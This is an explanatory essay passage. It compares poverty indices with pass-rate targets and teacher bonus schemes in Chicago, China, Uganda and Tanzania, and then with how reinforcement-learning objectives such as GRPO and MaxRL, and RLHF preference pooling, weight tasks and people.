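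In simulations by the International Food Policy Research Institute, which evaluated PROGRESA for the Mexican government, the payments reduced the headcount by about 10%, the poverty gap by about 30% and the squared gap by about 45%. A finance ministry that looked only at the headcount might have thought the programme mediocre. The larger reductions don't prove that the poorest families received more money, because even a small equal payment to every poor family reduces the squared gap by a larger percentage than the poverty gap.

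In a randomised trial of PROGRESA, the government started payments early in 320 villages and later in 186 others, so researchers could compare similar families with and without the programme. The trial gives strong evidence that the programme kept more children in school and raised families' consumption. But it provides almost no evidence about the choice of index, because officials used the same selection rules in both groups of villages. To test an index, the government would have had to select families by different rules in different villages.

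### The prosperity gap

The World Bank adopted a distribution-sensitive index of its own in 2023. Kraay and colleagues designed the prosperity gap to be easier to explain than the Watts index or the squared gap. It is the average factor by which people's incomes would have to be multiplied to reach a standard of prosperity, now $28 a day:

G = (1/n) × the sum of 28/yᵢ over the whole population

The same five people, who live on $1, $2, $2.90, $6 and $20 a day, have factors of 28, 14, 9.7, 4.7 and 1.4, which average 11.5. If the poorest person loses half her income, her factor doubles to 56 and the average rises to 17.1. An extra cent counts four times as much for someone on $1 as for someone on $2, because the weight is inversely proportional to the square of income.

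Unlike the poverty indices, the prosperity gap also counts people above its standard. Someone on $56 a day contributes 0.5, so the index improves slightly when a rich person becomes richer.

The index is very sensitive to the lowest incomes in a survey, which the British evidence suggests are the least reliable. A single person with a recorded income of one cent a day would contribute 2,800. The Bank's statisticians therefore raise any income below roughly a quarter of a dollar a day to that amount. In choosing this minimum, they still have to decide how much influence the very poorest should have, although the formula appears to determine it.

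The Bank reports the prosperity gap on its corporate scorecard as its measure of shared prosperity, alongside the extreme poverty rate. There is little sign that the measure has affected where money goes. The International Development Association, the part of the Bank that gives grants and cheap loans to the poorest countries, has long allocated most of its country funding using a formula based on population, average income per head and a rating of each government's performance. Two countries with the same figures for all three receive the same amount, even if one has far more people in deep poverty. Bank staff may propose different projects because of the new index, but there is no evidence of this yet.

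## What do school pass-rate targets show about thresholds?

A school that has to raise its pass rate is in the same position as a ministry with a poverty headcount target. The pass mark corresponds to the poverty line, and the pupils below it correspond to the poor.

Schools provide better evidence than poverty programmes because researchers often know how well each pupil was doing before a target took effect, so they can see who improved afterwards. Researchers have also run trials that randomly assigned schools different formulas for paying teachers.

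### Who gained in Chicago

In 1996 Chicago's school district began judging schools by how many pupils reached a set standard. The No Child Left Behind Act of 2002 extended this approach across the United States. Under the law, as Jacob describes it in *The Changing Federal Role in School Accountability*, states had to test reading and maths in grades 3 to 8 and publish the share of pupils in each school who were "proficient". That share had to rise to 100% by 2014. Schools that fell behind faced penalties that escalated from having to write an improvement plan to complete restructuring.

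In *Left Behind By Design*, Neal and Schanzenbach (2007) used earlier test scores to compare Chicago fifth graders (aged 10 or 11) of similar ability before and after each reform. After both reforms, reading and maths scores rose noticeably among pupils in the middle of the distribution. The weakest pupils scored no higher than before in either subject, and the evidence for the strongest was mixed. Teachers who concentrated on pupils near the pass mark would produce this pattern, since the strongest would pass anyway and the weakest had little chance of passing soon.

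Which pupils are near the pass mark depends on how high it is set. Suppose a pupil's score on the day varies around the score her teacher expects, with a standard deviation of 10 marks. She would then score within 10 marks of that expected score about two-thirds of the time. The table shows how much her chance of passing rises if she learns enough to add one mark to her expected score.

| Expected score | Rise in chance of passing if the mark is 50 | Rise in chance of passing if the mark is 30 |
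|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.05 points | 2.5 points |
| 30 | 0.6 points | 4.0 points |
| 40 | 2.5 points | 2.3 points |
| 50 | 4.0 points | 0.5 points |
| 60 | 2.3 points | 0.04 points |

If the pass mark is 50, a teacher who cares only about the target has almost no reason to help the pupil at 20, but lowering the mark to 30 makes that pupil one of the most valuable to help. The threshold is also less harsh here than it was for the ministry that knew everyone's income, because a teacher can't be sure who will pass and so has some reason to help pupils who are a fair way below the mark.

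Chicago's sixth graders offer a partial check on this, because the 1996 reform also required them to reach a minimum score to move up a grade, and that score was well below the standard used to judge schools. Neal and Schanzenbach conclude from the results for the two grades that the height of the standard determines how teachers divide their time between pupils of different ability. But sixth graders who risked repeating a year had their own reason to work harder, so the results may not be due to teachers alone. The study also did not observe lessons, so it inferred how teachers divided their time from test scores.

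### Why many studies found no neglect

Dozens of other studies have looked for this neglect of weak pupils, which education researchers call triage. Jacob describes their results as "all over the board". He lists the Chicago study, Krieg (2008) and Reback (2008) as finding evidence of triage. He lists more studies that found none: Springer; Ballou and Springer; Ladd and Lauen; Gaddis and Lauen; Chakrabarti; Reback, Rockoff and Schwartz; and his own work with Thomas Dee.

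Dee and Jacob compared states that already judged schools by test scores before 2002 with states that had to start because of the new law. On a national test that had no consequences for schools, the law raised maths scores on average and at both the top and the bottom of the ability distribution. In Florida, which had its own system before 2002, Hanley Chiang compared schools that had just received a failing grade with schools that had narrowly avoided one. Maths scores rose more in the schools that received the failing grade, especially among low-scoring pupils.

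Jacob concludes that these systems helped most pupils and helped low-performing and disadvantaged groups the most. He is partly assessing his own research, but the number of studies supporting this conclusion is hard to dismiss. Several differences in the systems and the studies could explain why Chicago's results don't fit this pattern.

The height of the standard affects which pupils are near the pass mark. The federal law let each state choose its own test and definition of proficiency, and Jacob notes that the standards varied wildly. In a state with an easy test, the pupils near the mark are the weak ones, so a school that concentrates on them helps the pupils it would tend to neglect if the test were hard.

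The effect on pupils also depends on the kind of pressure the school faces. David Deming and colleagues followed pupils from Texas high schools of the 1990s into adulthood. When a school risked the lowest rating, its pupils were more likely to complete a four-year degree and earned more at 25, and those with low earlier scores benefited most. When a school was trying to reach one of the higher ratings, low-scoring pupils got less education and earned less.

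Reporting results separately for different groups gives schools a further reason to help disadvantaged pupils. Under the 2002 law, a school could miss its target because too few of its poor pupils passed, even if its overall pass rate was high enough. Suppose a school has 100 pupils, of whom 20 are poor, and the target is 70%. If 69 of the other pupils and 6 of the poor pupils pass, the overall rate is 75%. If the target also applies to poor pupils separately, another 8 of them must pass. The 34-country simulation of cash transfers similarly set a separate poverty target for each country. Separate targets only affect how help is divided between groups, so the school can still choose the 8 poor pupils who are closest to passing.

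A school that must get every student over the mark can't neglect any of them. But in 2002 the deadline for the 100% target was twelve years away, and until then a school needed only enough passes for the current year.

The choice of test also affects what researchers find. According to Jacob, studies that use tests with nothing at stake for the school typically show no sign of triage. This suggests that the extra help for pupils near the pass mark was mostly coaching for one exam. If that was true in Chicago, the weakest pupils may have missed less real learning than their scores imply. Teaching is also harder to target than money. A ministry can pay one family and not its neighbour, but a teacher who explains fractions better to help the borderline pupils explains them better to the whole class.

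This evidence doesn't show that a threshold is a good formula. Most of these studies compare schools under more pressure with schools under less, and the pressure included publicity and penalties as well as a pass mark. Weak pupils could gain from all of these together and still gain less than they would have under a different formula. Testing that requires comparing two formulas that cost about the same.

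### Paying for every pupil's progress

In 2012 Gadi Barlevy and Derek Neal, the co-author of the Chicago study, proposed a way of paying teachers that has no pass mark. They called it pay for percentile. It works like this:

1. Officials use last year's test to group pupils from many schools who started at about the same level.
2. At the end of the year, they rank the pupils in each group on a new test.
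3. They pay each teacher a bonus in proportion to her pupils' percentile ranks.

With $1,000 to distribute for 100 pupils, each percentile point is worth about 20 cents. A teacher earns an extra $4 when a pupil finishes ahead of 40% of his group instead of 20%, whether the group is the weakest in the country or the strongest.

Barlevy and Neal proved that, with the right size of bonus, every teacher will put the efficient amount of effort into every pupil, stopping only when the extra learning is no longer worth the extra work. The proof needs some strong assumptions, including that teachers believe the contests are fair, which is why pupils compete only against others who started at the same level.

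The scheme removes the extra reward for helping pupils near the pass mark, but it doesn't add one for helping pupils at the bottom. A step up the ranking counts equally at every starting level, much as a dollar counts equally for every poor person under the poverty gap index, so the formula is not distribution-sensitive. If strong pupils respond better to teaching, a teacher can still earn more by concentrating on them.

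*Pay by Design* (Loyalka, Sylvia and colleagues, 2016) reports a trial of the scheme in 216 rural primary schools in poor counties of western China. The researchers left 52 schools without bonuses as a comparison group. In the rest, sixth-grade maths teachers competed for bonuses against teachers in other schools. The top bonus was worth one month's salary in some schools and two months' in others. In a third of the competing schools, the researchers scored teachers by their class's average mark at the end of the year, in another third by its average gain since the year before, and in the remaining third by pay for percentile.

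After a year, pay for percentile had raised maths scores by about 0.15 standard deviations, enough to move a typical pupil from the 50th percentile to the 56th. Bonuses based on the average gain or the average mark had no clear effect on average scores, and nor did doubling the bonuses. Pay for percentile did significantly better than bonuses based on the average gain. Its lead of 0.06 standard deviations over those based on the average mark could be chance, although it also did better in a statistical comparison of the whole spread of scores.

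None of the three formulas contains a threshold, so the trial tests whether averages have problems of their own. A teacher can raise the class average most by helping the pupils whose marks will rise most easily. The same is true of the average gain, because last year's marks are already fixed. Loyalka and colleagues found signs that teachers under both of these formulas focused on the pupils they expected to improve most, while teachers under pay for percentile did not.

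Yet neither average produced significant gains for pupils at any level, so favouritism within the class can't be the whole explanation. Fairness between teachers may matter more. A teacher with a weak class has little chance of winning a contest based on average marks, and may not bother to try. Using the average gain partly corrects for this, but it is a noisy measure, and a teacher may think some classes have more room to improve than others. The pay-for-percentile scheme changes both the weights on pupils and the fairness of the contest, and the trial can't separate the two effects.

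### When the incentive is there but the gains are not

In rural Uganda, the main official measure of a primary school is its pupils' results in the leaving exam at the end of seventh grade, and some schools encourage weak pupils to drop out before they can fail it. Gilligan, Karachiwalla and colleagues (2018), in *Educator Incentives and Educational Triage in Rural Primary Schools*, tested whether pay for percentile would give teachers a reason to keep those pupils. They offered bonuses to sixth-grade maths teachers in 149 schools for one year and compared the results with those of 150 schools without bonuses. The trial did not include a threshold scheme.

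Nearly two years after the trial began, 60% of pupils in the bonus schools were still attending, compared with 56% in the others. The bonuses had no clear effect on maths scores overall or on the share of pupils who passed the leaving exam. The benefits were concentrated in schools that had maths textbooks. In those schools, attendance was 64% with the bonuses and 57% without them, and pupils who had started in the top half scored 0.19 standard deviations higher on the harder questions. Pupils who had started in the bottom half made no measurable progress in maths, whether or not their school had textbooks.

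Gilligan and colleagues had tried to make weak pupils' progress count by including questions from every grade in the test and telling the bonus teachers in advance. A test with only sixth-grade questions would have worked like a high pass mark, because a pupil could learn a lot and still score zero. Pupils in the bottom quarter got fewer than half of the first- and second-grade questions right, and the vast majority of them got none of the fourth- and fifth-grade questions right.

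Their tentative explanation for the lack of gains is that teaching works best alongside a textbook, and a sixth-grade textbook is little use to a child working at second-grade level. Teachers reported more effort whether or not their schools had books, but the effort produced results only where pupils had books they could use.

The weakest pupils in Uganda gained nothing in maths under a formula that had no threshold and rewarded their progress as much as anyone else's. The lack of gains among Chicago's weakest pupils therefore does not by itself prove that a threshold caused teachers to neglect them. The stronger evidence from Chicago is that the results seemed to depend on how high the standard was.

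### Many thresholds instead of one

Another way to soften a threshold is to add more thresholds. For the five people in the earlier examples, with incomes of 2, 4, 7, 9 and 15, the average headcount ratio across every whole-number line from 1 to 10 is 0.36, which is exactly the poverty gap index for a line of 10. Each unit of income that a poor person gains takes her over one more line, so every unit lowers the average. With fewer lines, the match is rougher, and some gains fall between two lines and don't change the average.

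In *Designing Effective Teacher Performance Pay Programs*, Mbiti, Romero and Schipper (2023) compared this approach with pay for percentile in Tanzania. They randomly divided 180 state primary schools into three equal groups. For two years, teachers of the first three grades in one group earned bonuses through pay for percentile. Teachers of those grades in the second group earned a payment each time a pupil mastered one of several skills, which ranged from recognising letters to understanding a story in reading, and from counting to division in maths. The third group had no bonuses. The prize money per pupil was the same under both schemes, and the average bonus was about half a month's pay.

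The researchers set aside equal sums for each skill in a subject and divided each sum by the number of pupils who passed, so rarer passes were worth more. In the first year, a third grader who could multiply earned her teacher about $1.74, while one who could add earned $0.33. In poverty terms, the scheme paid more for getting people over the high lines than over the low ones, whereas a distribution-sensitive index would reward the low ones more.

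The researchers' model predicted that pay for percentile would produce more learning, and that teachers paid by thresholds would neglect the weakest and strongest pupils, but neither happened. The table shows the effects on combined maths and Swahili scores after two years, compared with the schools without bonuses.

| | Several thresholds | Pay for percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Gain on the test that determined bonuses | 0.22 standard deviations | 0.13 standard deviations |
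| Gain on a separate test with no bonuses attached | 0.10 standard deviations | 0.04 standard deviations |
| Long-run cost per pupil per year | $7.23 | $8.73 |

The difference between the schemes is only weakly significant on the first test and not significant on the second, so the safest conclusion is that the thresholds did at least as well. On the first test, they also produced about twice as much learning per dollar.

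Under both schemes, pupils made similar gains in the second year whatever their earlier achievement. Mbiti and colleagues also found no clustering of pupils around the pass marks, which would have suggested that teachers had targeted borderline cases. Most pupils were well above or well below a mark. In the first year, the gains had gone mainly to the best pupils under both schemes, especially under pay for percentile, which in theory should spread effort more evenly.

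### What simplicity is worth

None of the Tanzanian schools used a single pass mark, so the result there doesn't support using one. A single mark is most likely to distort teaching when many pupils are far from it and teachers can pick out the borderline ones for separate help. With several marks at different levels, nearly every pupil has one within reach. The marks in Tanzania also matched skills worth learning in their own right. Being able to read a sentence is a more meaningful change than moving from 49 to 50 on a test, so the argument that a threshold can mark a real change applies better here than to most poverty lines.

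It is less clear why pay for percentile did no better. The teachers seem to have understood it, since more than 90% knew that a weak pupil who came top of his group would earn them more than a strong pupil who came near the bottom of hers. But even a teacher who understands the scheme has nothing specific to aim for when her pupils are ranked against unknown children in other schools, whereas a list of skills shows her what to teach. Teachers under pay for percentile also expected bonuses 18% lower than the other group did, perhaps because the outcome of a contest is harder to predict.

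Pay for percentile worked better in schools where more teachers had experience with bonuses. All 180 schools had taken part in an earlier trial, in which some teachers earned bonuses for getting pupils over a single threshold. In schools where at least half the current teachers had been eligible for those bonuses, pay for percentile raised scores on the bonus test by 0.17 standard deviations in its first year, but it had no measurable effect that year in the other schools. The several-threshold scheme did at least as well as pay for percentile in both groups of schools.

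The Chinese trial shows that teachers can respond to a complicated formula, but the researchers gave them about two hours of training, a quiz, and a contract stamped by a government body. An education ministry might not manage that for every teacher in a country. Paying by thresholds needs only one test a year, but with this formula the ministry would also have to test pupils at the start and track each child from year to year. Even in the Tanzanian trial, about a fifth of pupils had no earlier score, and the researchers had to put them in a separate group.

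With human agents, a simple formula can beat one with better incentives on paper, provided that its thresholds are close enough together to include nearly everyone. It is unclear how long the advantage would last, since the Chinese and Ugandan teachers worked under their schemes for one year and the Tanzanian teachers for two. Mbiti and colleagues expect cheating and teaching to the test to become more of a problem over time. Pay for percentile uses only pupils' ranks, so officials can change the test's format every year to make it harder to coach for. They have less freedom to do this under a threshold scheme, because each year's pass mark has to mean the same as the last.

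## Where does the training of AI systems make the same choice?

Developers of AI systems have to do at least two kinds of aggregation. They combine a model's results on many tasks into one training score, and they combine many people's opinions of its answers into one reward. The formulas for combining tasks are nearly the same as those for combining incomes, even though a task, unlike a person, can't be poor. Combining opinions does involve real people, but the standard method doesn't record how much each person stands to gain or lose.

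### What right-or-wrong training maximises

When developers train a model on maths or programming problems, they often reward it only for correct answers. The model attempts each problem several times, and the goal is to raise the problem's pass rate, p, the probability that the model answers it correctly on one attempt.

Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, showed that several popular algorithms try to increase a quantity of the same form:

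the average over all tasks of h(p)

Here h is a function that rises with p. Its form depends on how much weight the algorithm gives each attempt when it adjusts the model. Engineers usually choose these weights to reduce random noise in training, but the choice also changes the objective.

Suppose a model attempts a problem 16 times and gets 4 answers right.

- REINFORCE, the simplest method, adds up the adjustments that would make each right answer more likely and divides by 16. On average this increases the pass rate itself, so h(p) = p.
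- Rejection sampling throws away the wrong answers and averages the adjustments for the right ones, so it divides by 4. This makes the result larger by a factor of about 1/p. Since 1/p is the slope of log p, h(p) is close to log p.
- GRPO, which the Chinese company DeepSeek published in 2024, compares each attempt's mark with the average mark and divides by the standard deviation of the marks, √(p(1 − p)). The matching function is close to h(p) = 2 arcsin √p.

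Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng (2025) arrived at the same function for GRPO in *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization*. Davis and Recht say they aren't sure why this function would be a good way to scale pass rates.

### Pass rates as incomes

Davis and Recht don't discuss poverty, but most of these objectives can be rewritten as poverty indices. If we treat each task's pass rate p as its income and set the poverty line at 1, the task's shortfall is 1 − p, the chance that one attempt fails. The chance that k independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)^k, which is the task's contribution to the FGT index with α = k. Its contribution to the Watts index is −log p.

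So an algorithm that raises the average pass rate lowers a poverty gap index, and an algorithm that raises the chance of at least one success in two attempts lowers a squared poverty gap index. AI researchers call the chance of at least one success in k attempts "pass@k".

The five people from the earlier examples, with incomes of 2, 4, 7, 9 and 15 and a poverty line of 10, correspond to five tasks with pass rates of 0.2, 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1. Averaged across the tasks, one attempt fails 36% of the time, and two attempts both fail 22% of the time. These figures equal the five people's gap index of 0.36 and squared gap of 0.22.

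The World Bank's prosperity gap also has an equivalent. With the standard set at 1, each task contributes 1/p, which is also the average number of attempts the model needs to get one right answer. The average across the five tasks is 2.2 attempts.

A right-or-wrong reward acts more like the gap index than a headcount, even though each answer either passes or fails, because the model's answers to the same problem vary from one attempt to the next. Raising the pass rate on one problem from 10% to 20% adds as much to the expected score as raising it on another from 90% to 100%.

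A headcount would be the number of tasks on which the pass rate reaches a required level, such as 90%. A developer who used that count to choose between versions of a model would have the same reason as the ministry to favour near misses. Majority voting is close to a headcount. If a model answers a yes-or-no question 101 times and only the most common answer counts, a pass rate of 40% gives it about a 2% chance of being right, and a pass rate of 60% gives it about a 98% chance. Nearly all the gain in accuracy from raising the pass rate therefore comes when the rate is close to 50%.

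Pass@k also becomes a kind of headcount when k is very large. As *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) points out, pass@k then counts every task the model can solve at all, however rarely.

### How much each task counts

A task's welfare weight is how much the objective improves when the task's pass rate rises slightly. The table gives the weights at three pass rates. Only comparisons within a row are meaningful, because developers can rescale a whole objective by changing the size of the training steps.

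| Objective for each task | Matching poverty index | Weight at p = 0.1 | Weight at p = 0.5 | Weight at p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass rate | Poverty gap | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Pass@2 | Squared gap | 1.8 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Logarithm of the pass rate | Watts | 10 | 2 | 1.1 |
| Fewest attempts per right answer | Prosperity gap | 100 | 4 | 1.2 |
| GRPO | None | 3.3 | 2 | 3.3 |

GRPO is the exception. Its weight is the same at pass rates of 0.1 and 0.9 and lowest at 0.5, so among tasks the model already gets right more than half the time, the easier ones count for more. This breaks the transfer principle. Suppose a training step changes the pass rates of two tasks from 0.6 and 0.9 to 0.5 and 1. The average stays at 0.75, and the squared gap and the Watts index both get worse, but GRPO's objective improves.

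The five tasks show how much this can matter. The ministry's two ways of spending its budget correspond to raising the tasks at 0.7 and 0.9 to 1, and to raising those at 0.2 and 0.4 to 0.5. GRPO's objective is shown here on a scale from 0 to 1.

| What training achieves | Average pass rate | Watts index (lower is better) | GRPO's objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Perfects the two nearly solved tasks | 0.72 | 0.51 | 0.75 |
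| Raises the two hardest to 0.5 | 0.72 | 0.37 | 0.69 |

Both outcomes improve the average pass rate equally. GRPO's objective improves about twice as much when the model perfects tasks it could already nearly do, so it ranks the two outcomes in the same order as a headcount with the poverty line set at a pass rate of 1.

The arcsine is an idealisation that becomes accurate when the model makes many attempts per task. Engineers also add a small constant to the standard deviation before dividing, and the larger the constant, the closer GRPO comes to raising the plain average. When every attempt at a task gets the same mark, the model learns nothing from that task. If the model gets a task right 99% of the time and makes 16 attempts, all 16 will be right in about 85% of cases. The extra weight on very easy tasks is therefore smaller in practice than the formula implies.

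Developers can remove the extra weight in at least two ways. A variant called Dr. GRPO leaves out the division by the standard deviation. According to *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026), this gives every unit of pass rate the same weight again but makes the noise vary more between tasks. Another method multiplies GRPO's adjustments by the failure rate, 1 − p. The weights at the three pass rates are then 3, 1 and 0.33, so harder tasks always count for more and the objective satisfies the transfer principle. Thrampoulidis and colleagues show that the developers of Kimi 1.5, a Chinese language model, effectively did this by having it practise failed problems more often.

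### Why GRPO still concentrates on medium tasks

*DisCO* (2025) describes GRPO in what looks like the opposite way. It argues that GRPO concentrates on questions of intermediate difficulty and gives little weight to hard and easy ones. It gives the weight as √(p(1 − p)), which is largest at p = 1/2, whereas the weight in the table above is 1/√(p(1 − p)).

Both descriptions are correct, because the two weights apply to different quantities. The weight in the table applies to one unit of pass rate. The weight in *DisCO* applies to the contrast between the model's right and wrong answers, which the algorithm uses to update the model. A given change in the model moves the pass rate most when p is near one half, and hardly moves it when the model almost always fails or almost always succeeds.

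The strength of a training step equals the weight on the pass rate p multiplied by p(1 − p), which measures how easily the pass rate moves.

| Objective | Strength at p = 0.1 | Strength at p = 0.5 | Strength at p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass rate | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| GRPO | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Logarithm of the pass rate | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.10 |

Relative to medium tasks, GRPO therefore gives hard and easy tasks more weight than plain reward does, but medium tasks still get the most. Training on plain reward counts every unit of reward equally, much as a ministry that minimises the poverty gap counts every unit of income shortfall equally, so it improves most on tasks where progress is easiest.

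This matters most when the training set is full of hard problems, because the easier ones among them then have pass rates nearer to one half and improve faster. *Don't Let Gains FADE* reports that GRPO raised pass rates the most overall, but raised them more on easy problems than on hard ones. Algorithms that put more weight on hard problems raised pass rates less overall, but more evenly across problems.

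### Training on the logarithm

*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Tajwar et al., 2026) provides the most thorough test of a distribution-sensitive objective for tasks. Its method, MaxRL, subtracts the average mark from each attempt's mark, as GRPO does, but then divides the result by the average mark. This change takes one line of code.

MaxRL approximates the logarithm by using a series:

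−log p = (1 − p) + (1 − p)²/2 + (1 − p)³/3 + …

In poverty terms, the Watts index is the gap index, plus half the squared gap index, plus a third of the next FGT index, and so on. If the model makes N attempts at each task, MaxRL optimises approximately the first N terms of this series. Extra attempts make training less noisy with either plain reward or MaxRL, but with MaxRL they also bring the objective closer to the full logarithm.

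Cutting the series short also limits the weight on the hardest tasks to at most N. With 16 attempts, a task with a pass rate of 1% has a weight of about 15, compared with 100 under the full logarithm. The World Bank's minimum income similarly limits the weight on the poorest people in its prosperity gap.

Tajwar and colleagues compared MaxRL with GRPO and with RLOO, a less noisy version of REINFORCE that also raises the plain pass rate. They used four kinds of task:

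- In image classification, researchers can calculate the logarithm directly and train on it. With enough attempts per image, MaxRL closely matched the results of doing so. REINFORCE made almost no progress from a low starting pass rate.
- They trained a small model on a supply of a million different mazes. With 4 attempts per maze, MaxRL did better than RLOO did with 128, and with 16 attempts it did better than GRPO did with 128.
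- On a fixed set of school maths problems, GRPO and RLOO improved faster at first and peaked after about 10 passes through the data. MaxRL overtook them after about 30 passes and reached a higher peak.
- They trained language models with 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters on about 50,000 harder maths problems. MaxRL matched or beat GRPO on single attempts in four maths tests. Across the eight combinations of model and test, it raised pass@k above both GRPO and the untrained model in seven.

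In the last of these experiments, MaxRL also found at least one right answer to more of the training problems. GRPO and RLOO tended to push pass rates towards 0 or 1, so the model became reliable on some problems and almost never solved others, while MaxRL kept pass rates spread out. Tajwar and colleagues suspect that GRPO's extra weight on easy tasks helps push pass rates to the extremes when a dataset contains many such tasks, but they haven't tested this.

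The method works only with right-or-wrong marks, and it learns nothing from a task if every attempt fails. A problem with a pass rate of 1% yields no right answer in 16 attempts about 85% of the time. Davis and Recht point out that the algorithm needs some correct answers to learn from, so no choice of h can help with a problem the model never solves. This is an important difference from poverty relief, where a ministry can give money to someone who has none.

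### Is the extra weight worth having?

Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any h over the plain pass rate. If a model can eventually learn to answer every question correctly, every choice of h leads to a pass rate of 1 on every question. Similarly, a government with enough money to lift everyone over the poverty line wouldn't need to choose an index. The choice matters when training stops before that point, or when the model can't learn everything. Even then, Davis and Recht expect the best choice to vary from case to case.

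Davis and Recht also question one theoretical argument for the logarithm. Tajwar and colleagues favour it partly because it is the standard objective for learning from labelled examples, where it has a clear statistical meaning as the likelihood of the data. Davis and Recht note that this meaning doesn't carry over naturally to problems with many acceptable answers.

Extra weight on hard tasks can also make a model worse at other tasks, because a change that improves one may harm another. *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (2026) gives an artificial example with an easy question, which the model gets right 86% of the time, and a hard one, which it gets right 10% of the time. The changes to the model that would help each question are almost exactly opposite. Training on pass@10 gives the easy question almost no weight, because ten attempts at it would almost never all fail. A step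 of this training therefore raises pass@10 but lowers the average success rate on a single attempt. Under any distribution-sensitive objective, some exchanges like this count as improvements, just as the squared gap may fall when a policy takes more from the less poor than it gives to the poorest. Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on whether users will try once or many times.

*RL2ML* (Zheng, 2026) considers a family of objectives with weights equal to 1/p raised to a power γ. The plain pass rate has γ = 0, the logarithm has γ = 1, and larger values put more weight on the hardest tasks. Zheng's mathematical analysis suggests that no single γ is best. Large values make training depend heavily on rare successes, which adds noise, and the hardest tasks may barely respond anyway. Zheng also warns that changing γ changes the size of the training steps, so researchers who don't allow for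 this may credit an objective with an improvement that came from larger steps.

However, distribution-sensitive weights evidently don't guarantee better results, even on hard problems. *Is it RL or Data?* (2026) compared GRPO with carefully tuned rejection sampling on three sets of training problems. Rejection sampling has distribution-sensitive weights, close to those of the logarithm. With each set, GRPO scored between 8 and 11 percentage points higher on the main test, and more than half of its improvement over the original model came from the hardest problems.

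This doesn't directly contradict the MaxRL results, because rejection sampling learns nothing from wrong answers, while GRPO and MaxRL use them. Together, the two experiments suggest that learning from wrong answers may matter more than the weights, and that the logarithm helps when an algorithm does that too. But the experiments used different models and problems, so this is only a plausible reading.

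### Adding up people's opinions

A checker can't mark qualities such as helpfulness or politeness right or wrong, so developers often train models for them using reinforcement learning from human feedback. They show people two responses to the same request and ask which is better. They then fit a reward model to everyone's pooled choices, which assigns a reward r to each response, and train the language model to produce responses with high rewards.

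The usual method assumes that the probability of someone preferring response a to response b is

e^r(a) / (e^r(a) + e^r(b))

Under the Bradley–Terry model, developers choose the rewards that make people's pooled choices as likely as possible. Every comparison counts equally, so the method weights people by how many comparisons they make, although developers rarely present it that way. Someone who makes twice as many comparisons as someone else has twice the influence, and someone whom the developers never asked has none.

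Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that researchers originally designed reward models to learn one person's preferences. When developers pool many people's preferences, the training becomes equivalent to the Borda count, provided the reward model is flexible enough to give any reward to any response. Under the Borda count, a response earns a point each time a voter ranks it above an alternative. The Borda count ranks responses rather than people, so unlike Sen's poverty index, it gives nobody extra weight for being worse off.

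Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) describe the result differently in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*. Under their assumptions, a model trained on pooled choices affects people's welfare as if it answered each question by picking a participant at random and copying her choice. They mainly assume that each person values a response by a weighted sum of its features, and that the mix of questions is the same in later use as in training.

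Suppose there is only one question, and 60 of 100 people prefer answer A while 40 prefer answer B. The trained model will give answer A 60% of the time. If A benefits each of the 60 by 1 unit and harms each of the other 40 by 5 units, it does far more harm than good, but the model will still give it 60% of the time. When each person always chooses the same answer, their choices show which answer they prefer but not how strongly they prefer it.

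An advantage of counting only the direction of each choice is that people can't gain influence by exaggerating how much they care. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that pooled training gives participants no reason to misreport in this case.

### When the reward goes against everyone

Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, tested reward models much as economists had tested poverty indices, using two requirements from the theory of voting:

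- Pareto optimality: if everyone prefers response a to response b, then a must get the higher reward.
- Pairwise majority consistency: if the majority's choices between pairs of responses form a consistent ranking, and some reward model of the permitted kind could produce it, then the rewards must follow that ranking.

Every standard voting method meets the first requirement. Ge and colleagues proved that the Bradley–Terry method can fail both when the reward is a weighted sum of a response's features. So can any method that fits such a reward by minimising a convex penalty for disagreeing with people's choices, apart from some degenerate cases. (A later study found an incorrect value in the proof, which its authors say can be corrected.)

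*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) uses a small example to explain how a method built on people's choices could go against all of them. In the example, one voter judges responses by friendliness and accuracy, and cares twice as much about accuracy.

| Response | Friendliness | Accuracy | Value to the voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
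| B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | −0.01 | 0.01 | 0.005 |

The voter slightly prefers C to B. Suppose the reward model's weights are limited in size. The best fit then puts almost all the weight on friendliness, because friendliness clearly separates A from B and C. This wrongly gives C a lower reward than B, but B and C are so similar that the mistake barely affects the fit.

When several voters disagree about a comparison, a large difference in reward fits one side's choices very badly, so the best fit keeps the weights small, much as the limit does. Common comparisons and large differences then use up most of the available weight, which can leave too little for a small point on which everyone agrees. The Sen index had a comparable flaw in that it failed subgroup consistency.

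More flexible reward models don't necessarily solve the problem. Hollender and Kraiczy proved that unanimity can still fail when the reward is a polynomial of any fixed degree, or a small neural network with one hidden layer. They also found that, under idealised conditions, training a weighted-sum reward on evenly spread comparisons restores unanimity. Even then, the majority requirement can fail. These theorems show that failures are possible, but not how often they happen in the much larger reward models that companies use.

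Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, measured the failures on real data. The data came from an earlier experiment in which each member of a five-person group ranked four AI-written statements about a public issue. They fitted weighted-sum rewards to random samples of 500 groups. The Bradley–Terry method reversed 2.2% of the preferences that a whole group shared, and 17.5% of those held by at least a majority. Their own method, which penalises such reversals, cut these to 0.4% and 1.4%. They counted reversals on the same rankings used for fitting, so both methods might do worse on new responses.

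Ge and colleagues also designed a voting rule that meets both requirements. It fills the ranking from the top, giving each place to the remaining response that wins the most majority contests. It skips a response if placing it there would contradict a unanimous preference or create a ranking that no weighted-sum reward could produce.

Neither requirement protects a badly affected minority, though. Unanimity doesn't apply when people disagree, and majority consistency requires the reward to follow 51 people who care slightly over 49 who care a great deal. Like a headcount, majority consistency counts the people on each side without measuring how much each would lose.

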